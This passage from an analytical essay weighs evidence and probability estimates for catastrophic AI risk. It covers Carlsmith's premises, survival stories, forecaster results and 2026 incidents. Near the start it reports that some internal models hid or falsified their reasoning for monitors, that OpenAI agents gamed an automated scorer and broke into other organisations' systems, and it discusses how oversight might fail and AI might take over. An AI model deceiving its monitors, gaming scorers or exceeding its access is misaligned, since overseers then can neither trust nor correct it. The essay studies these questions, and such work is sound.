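*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from late November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. They said many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. The models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely.

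The sources were anonymous, and worried employees may be more likely to talk to a reporter, so the article can't show how common these doubts are. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so had drawbacks.

Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. This would protect the public from misuse, but Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The July attack is good evidence for that, since OpenAI had always meant to keep the model mainly responsible internal. Keeping the best models inside a few companies would also give outside defenders weaker tools and leave the public knowing less about what AI can do. If the models were obedient, it would concentrate power in the hands of whoever controlled them, a danger that Davidson, Finnveden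 and Hadshar describe.

### Why contained incidents are weak evidence about stronger systems

People who trust institutions can find a lot of support for that trust in these events. The companies disclosed embarrassing failures, paused profitable work and gave outsiders access, all within about four months and mostly before any court or legislature had acted. Jedlička's argument that people respond to growing dangers looks stronger after 2026 than it did before.

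The responses also came late. OpenAI missed a warning in May, and Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its incidents. The agents moved much faster. Greenblatt reports that more than 50 agents had posted on the new board within a few hours of its first message. A delay of weeks was tolerable because these agents were mostly pursuing a better test score. The same delay would be much more dangerous with a system that was trying to copy itself elsewhere or gain lasting control.

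Even a long run of contained incidents would leave a lot of uncertainty. If safeguards failed one time in 20, companies would still have about a 21% chance of containing 30 separate incidents in a row (0.95³⁰). This calculation assumes that the next system is no harder to contain than the previous ones. It also leaves out any incident that nobody noticed, which matters more if AI gets better at hiding.

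OpenAI's agents were fairly easy to investigate once someone looked, because they crashed a service, left tens of thousands of messages and files, and wrote down much of their reasoning. They tried to fool the automated scorer but rarely seemed to try to deceive people. A stronger system might do none of these things. If Mills's sources are right, some unreleased models already reveal less of their reasoning.

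The incidents are also weak evidence that a superintelligence would defeat every defence. Most of the serious ones happened in tests where people had told the models to hack and had turned safeguards off. The agents misbehaved early, whereas the AI in Bostrom's treacherous turn behaves well until it is strong enough to win. Their early misbehaviour gave OpenAI and Anthropic a chance to improve their defences while the damage was still small.

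## Probability estimates and why experts disagree

A run of contained incidents doesn't settle how likely a catastrophe is, so several researchers have tried to estimate the chance directly, with very different results. One group of sceptical forecasters put the risk by 2100 at 0.12%, while MIRI's leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% without an aggressive policy response. The most informative estimates divide the question into steps, because readers can then change one assumption and see how much the total changes.

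### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considered AI systems that make plans, understand what they could gain from power, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking, persuasion or scientific research. These systems wouldn't have to be superintelligent. Each premise in the table is conditional on the ones above it. The first column of figures is Carlsmith's, and the other two redo the calculation.

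| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Disempowerment certain | Powerful AI by 2070 also certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 100% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% | 65% |
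| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All six | 5% | 13% | 20% |

Assumptions about power matter most in the fifth premise. Carlsmith gave it only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far less than losing control of everything. Failures on that scale could lead to recalls, new laws or even worldwide bans. Nuclear accidents helped to reduce the use of nuclear power, and countries have avoided human cloning mainly for ethical reasons. Someone who thinks the systems could overcome any such response would set the premise to 100%, which multiplies the total probability by 2.5, while becoming certain that powerful AI will arrive by 2070 multiplies it by only about 1.5.

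Assuming near-omnipotent AI would probably raise the probability of the fourth premise too, because Carlsmith's doubts about it included the chance that people would respond to early warnings and that the systems' abilities would be limited. Setting that premise to 100% as well brings the total probability to 30%. Nearly all the remaining doubt is then about whether people build such systems and whether they can make them safe, which is close to the alignment-only assumption.

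In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Raising the probability of either the third or the fifth premise from 40% to 80% would be enough to do that. He had never claimed much precision. His low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) describes how the forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters for their own probabilities for the premises. Reviewers of the original report used the same six premises but reached totals that differed by a factor of about a million.

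### What a long chain can hide

Splitting a risk into many steps can make it look too small. People are often reluctant to call any step nearly certain, so adding steps tends to lower the final estimate. Someone who never goes above 90% will get at most 53% from six steps and 28% from twelve, even if the twelve describe the same events in more detail. People also find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. A person who gives the fifth premise 40% may still be picturing today's world rather than one where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage.

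Carlsmith tried to check for this by reducing the argument to three premises and giving them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Multiplied together, these again came to about 5%, but he admitted that he was by then used to thinking in terms of six premises. He also pointed out that a short argument has the opposite fault, because it can hide how many separate things have to happen.

The more serious objection is that disaster could come by a route the premises don't cover. Carlsmith accepted this and said that estimates based on the premises were lower bounds. He would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking that didn't quite fit the premises. He left out cases in which AI gives the wrong people power, so his figure excludes the coups that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. If there were three other routes, each with an independent 3% chance, the total would rise from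 5% to about 13%, as large an increase as making the fifth premise certain would produce.

Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, modelled uncertainty about the probability of each step and found that it pulls the distribution of total risk towards the low end. For example, suppose the true chance of each of six steps is equally likely to be 30% or 90%. Each step then averages 60%, and the average chance that all six happen is about 5%. But in about two thirds of the possible cases that chance is 2% or less, and a few cases with mostly high values pull up the average. Bates is right that the typical case is less worrying than the average, but anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention should still use the average, because it includes the cases where prevention matters most.

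### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the question round and ask what would have to go right. They start from a two-step argument, that AI will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either step fails, and they describe four ways this could happen:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
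- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make AI that powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals prevent it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that has destructive goals.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four safeguards fail. The next table gives the chances of success that several imaginary people might assign to each safeguard, assuming the earlier ones have failed.

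| | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | All four fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |

Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist's numbers are unreasonable, given the problems with each story. To keep the total risk at 5% or less, even someone who sees an 80% chance of one of the two plateaus has to give at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight works if neither plateau happens.

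The model is useful for testing the alignment-only assumption because alignment is only one of its four safeguards. If the moderate optimist learned that alignment would certainly fail, the risk would double to 12.5%, but humanity would still probably survive. If the AI were also nearly omnipotent, oversight would fail too. The risk would then be 25%, and humanity would survive only if nobody built the AI. Alignment, as the model defines it, requires more than obedience to users.

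Cappelen and colleagues' case against oversight depends heavily on how powerful the AI is. They argue that arbitrarily powerful systems would need arbitrarily reliable safety mechanisms, and that there is a limit to how reliable people can make them. A weaker system could be safe with less reliable mechanisms. Their case also depends on the time span, because they look ahead a few thousand years. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing each year, it would have a 93% chance of lasting 75 years but only a 5% chance of lasting 3,000.

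This makes the moderate optimist's 6% hard to compare with Carlsmith's 5%, which covers the period to 2070. The two estimates also cover different outcomes. Cappelen and colleagues include extinction, near-extinction and a loss of autonomy so severe that people can't make meaningful choices. They exclude a future in which AI holds political power but leaves people fairly free in their own lives, which Carlsmith would probably count as disempowerment.

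### Whether the safeguards fail together

As with Carlsmith's premises, each safeguard's chance of failure has to be estimated assuming the earlier ones have failed. The moderate optimist's 6% could be far too low if that person judged each safeguard separately. Imagine two equally likely worlds. In one, governments are weak and AI improves very fast, so each safeguard has a 90% chance of failing. In the other, each has a 10% chance. Every safeguard still has a 50% chance of failing overall, but the chance that all four fail is about 33%. If the first safeguard fails, humanity is probably in the more dangerous world, so the chance of the second failing rises to 82%, and the chance for each later one, if those before it have failed, is about 90%.

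A fast takeoff could link the failures in this way because it would leave less time to agree on a ban, do alignment research and build monitoring systems. A race between the United States and China could weaken the same three safeguards.

But one safeguard's failure can also help another to succeed. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety system stops an AI from destroying a city. Because the city survives, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the safety system and destroys humanity. If the system had failed in 2030, the accident might have led to a ban. They therefore want people to plan how to turn accidents into policy, though they don't recommend causing any. This idea gained modest support in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. The pauses were short, however,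 and a ban would have to last for thousands of years.

Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, objects that the four stories neglect worlds with many superhuman AI systems, where aligned systems might restrain the others. More generally, a list of ways to survive may leave some out, so it gives an upper bound on the risk, just as a list of steps to disaster gives a lower bound. Dung recommends using both methods.

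In a reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept both points and agree to add a fifth story. Giving it a 50% chance would halve the moderate optimist's risk estimate to 3%. But they doubt that many systems would necessarily be safer than one. If aligned and misaligned systems bargained, humanity might keep a share of the world's resources, but the systems might fight instead, and the aligned ones might be weaker because safety measures can reduce capability. The fifth story also requires some aligned systems to exist, which is less likely in worlds where alignment has generally failed.

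The bounds are most useful for checking whether one person's views are consistent. Someone whose chain gives a 20% risk and whose survival stories give 6%, for the same outcome and period, has made a mistake. The bounds don't apply to every AI-related disaster. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge, for instance, that an AI race could lead to nuclear war before anyone builds an extremely powerful system.

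### What forecasters expected

Another approach is to ask people with a good record of prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* introduces the results of a tournament the institute ran from June to October 2022, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts discussed their forecasts and tried to persuade each other. Superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, while AI experts gave 12%, according to a post by Hadshar and the institute.

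The tournament had questions about catastrophe and extinction but no separate one about permanent disempowerment. Like RAND, some forecasters thought AI would find it hard to kill people in remote places, but that difficulty is little reason to doubt that AI could take control.

The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group gave a 20% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptical group 0.12%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months but came little closer to agreeing.

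A gap that large can come from ordinary disagreements about each step. If one person gives each of six steps a three-in-four chance and another gives each a one-in-three chance, their overall estimates are 18% and 0.14%. Those disagreements might have a common cause, such as different views of how far intelligence can be turned into power.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by 2025. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. Across that contest and three other benchmarks, superforecasters gave what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave it 24.6%.

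Both groups expected too much from green technology, so they weren't simply cautious about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, above the superforecasters' median forecast of $4.50 and the experts' of $3.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple rule that continued existing trends.

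The superforecasters' misses on AI are a good reason to distrust their view of when powerful AI will arrive, but a weaker reason to distrust their view of what it would do. In Carlsmith's calculation, being certain that such AI will arrive raises the estimated risk by only about half, far too little to take 2.13% to 12%. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no relationship between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so choosing the most accurate forecasters doesn't settle which risk estimate to believe.

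### Which premises people dispute

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the sources of disagreement in people's arguments about AI. They used several language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI, and the premises behind them, from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They paired each of the 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with each of the 106 pessimistic ones, identified the pairs that contradicted each other, and looked for the premises where the two arguments first diverged.

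Of these basic disagreements, 40% were about causal claims, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts, and 11% about values. The optimists and pessimists mostly agreed that extinction would be terrible but disagreed about what would lead to it.

One example is the disagreement between Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer sceptical of catastrophic risk, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun argued that personal AI assistants would block manipulative AI much as spam filters block junk mail, and that advances would spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. Yampolskiy compared permanently safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because extremely complex software would have to stay free of errors for a century or more. The models traced their disagreement to whether AI would improve gradually, whether other AI systems could make failures recoverable, and whether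 past success with countermeasures was relevant. All three questions are about how large an advantage a dangerous system would have over its opponents.

Yampolskiy and LeCun also applied different standards. Yampolskiy argued that nobody could guarantee safety forever, while LeCun argued that the danger was manageable. A 1% risk would be consistent with both arguments.

The study covers guests on one podcast, and the models had to fill in at least one unstated premise in 76% of the arguments. Speakers left about 40% of their value judgements and definitions unstated, and about a third of their causal premises. Koçak and colleagues point out that research can narrow causal disagreements and that time can settle forecasts. But nobody can safely test the most important causal question, which is whether people could stop a hostile superintelligence.

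### What academic papers leave out

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, examined unstated assumptions in academic writing. The three researchers, all at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, searched two databases of peer-reviewed work in September 2024 and found 233 papers. They removed duplicates and papers that weren't mainly about AI and existential risk, then analysed the remaining 81. At least two of the three read each paper.

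Almost none of the papers discussed the material, institutional or economic conditions that a dangerous AI would depend on, such as chips, data centres, investment and politics. Most treated AI as an independent agent whose abilities would keep growing. One exception was a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, which considered resource shortages and the physical limits on chips. Many papers also defined an uncontrollable AI by its consciousness or sentience, although the standard argument doesn't require either.

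These findings support the complaint that many arguments go straight from capability to power. They don't support the further conclusion by Bareis and colleagues that the futures in these papers are closer to speculation than to plausible dangers that policymakers should prioritise. A paper that ignores data centres has an incomplete argument, but filling the gap could make the danger look larger or smaller. For example, if a few companies own most of the computing power, they might find it easier both to shut down a rogue system and to seize power.

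Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that the databases they searched miss part of the debate. The search excluded Bostrom's book and many influential reports and blog posts. It predated "AI as Normal Technology", *AI 2027* and RAND's extinction study, all of which discuss at least some of the missing conditions. Carlsmith's report also covers competition between developers, the incentives to deploy unsafe systems and how society might correct its mistakes.

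The review also objects that numbers give guesses an air of scientific precision. This is a fair criticism, particularly of estimates that don't state their assumptions. Carlsmith's figures are less open to it because readers can see and replace each step. Without numbers, people would still be guessing, and their guesses would be harder to compare.

### Near-term agreement and what 2026 changed

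In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project. It grew out of a workshop where people from both sides looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none.

Much of the statement concerns strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do on a computer, including learning new tasks, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that its arrival within a decade would not be normal at all. They also agreed that alignment was unsolved, that nobody should give AI autonomous control of critical systems, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

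They still disagreed about whether automated research could produce strong AGI quickly and whether controls would keep working as AI became superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected people to outperform AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

Some of the shared expectations have aged badly:

| Expectation in November 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI won't independently discover new science by early 2029 | Overtaken in mathematics |
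| Before strong AGI, AI won't work autonomously for long periods | Largely overtaken in software |
| Before strong AGI, research will speed up, but not dramatically | In doubt, since Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace |
| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | No longer a safe point of agreement |
| AI may match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | On course |
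| AI may still fail at simple everyday tasks in 2029 | Still plausible |

The change is clearest in mathematics. Williams describes how a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, two months after reports that AI had solved another of the field's million-dollar problems. AI is clearly contributing far more than the statement anticipated, although the original expectation could still hold if "independently" rules out any human involvement. It may hold for longer in sciences that depend on slow experiments.

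On autonomy, the best models can now finish software tasks that take a person about a week, and OpenAI's agents organised a large break-in without anyone directing them. Forecasts have also changed. When the statement appeared, its three signatories from the AI Futures Project gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. A year later, the group's forecasters gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

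The prediction that AI would be unreliable has been more accurate so far. The statement's example was that in 2029 AI might still sometimes make serious mistakes when booking a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. In Epoch AI's November tests, no model met the standard expected of an employee on any task.

This evidence suggests that both sides underestimated the speed of progress, and it counts more heavily against the slower forecast. It does little to settle whether controls would fail against a much stronger system. The two sides could agree about the near future while disagreeing about catastrophe because their main dispute was about systems that didn't exist yet. They said they were working together on measurements that might show earlier which future was coming.

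### Speed, scale and direction

Williams divides the case for imminent superintelligence into three claims: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human at nearly everything, and those systems will transform the world shortly afterwards. Each claim covers the direction of change, its speed and its scale. Williams sympathises with sceptics who accept how fast AI has improved but doubt these claims, partly because extraordinary changes are rare and predictions of them need extraordinary evidence.

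Williams argues that the best sceptical points show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence less powerful and more uneven, and social change more gradual. They don't show that AI will stop getting better at research, stay below human ability or leave society much as it is.

Doubts about speed and doubts about scale affect the risk estimate differently. If slower progress cut Carlsmith's first premise from 65% to 30%, the risk by 2070 would fall from 5% to about 2%. Much of that fall would come from the 2070 deadline, because the risk once such systems became possible would still be about 8%. Delay would reduce the danger itself only if people used the time well. If AI turned out to be less powerful, the fifth premise might fall from 40% to 10%, which would lower the risk by 2070 to about 1% and the risk once such systems became possible to about 2%.

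Someone can accept the direction of AI progress without thinking catastrophe is likely, since AI could go on overtaking people at one task after another without any system becoming able to defeat everyone else. Still, Williams thinks none of the sceptical arguments is conclusive, so sceptics have to allow for being wrong, and that possibility can account for most of their estimate. For example, a sceptic might be 80% sure that the fifth premise has only a 10% chance of being true, but think it would otherwise be certain. They should then give it 28%, which raises their overall estimate of catastrophe to nearly 4%, about three times what it would be if they were sure of the 10%.
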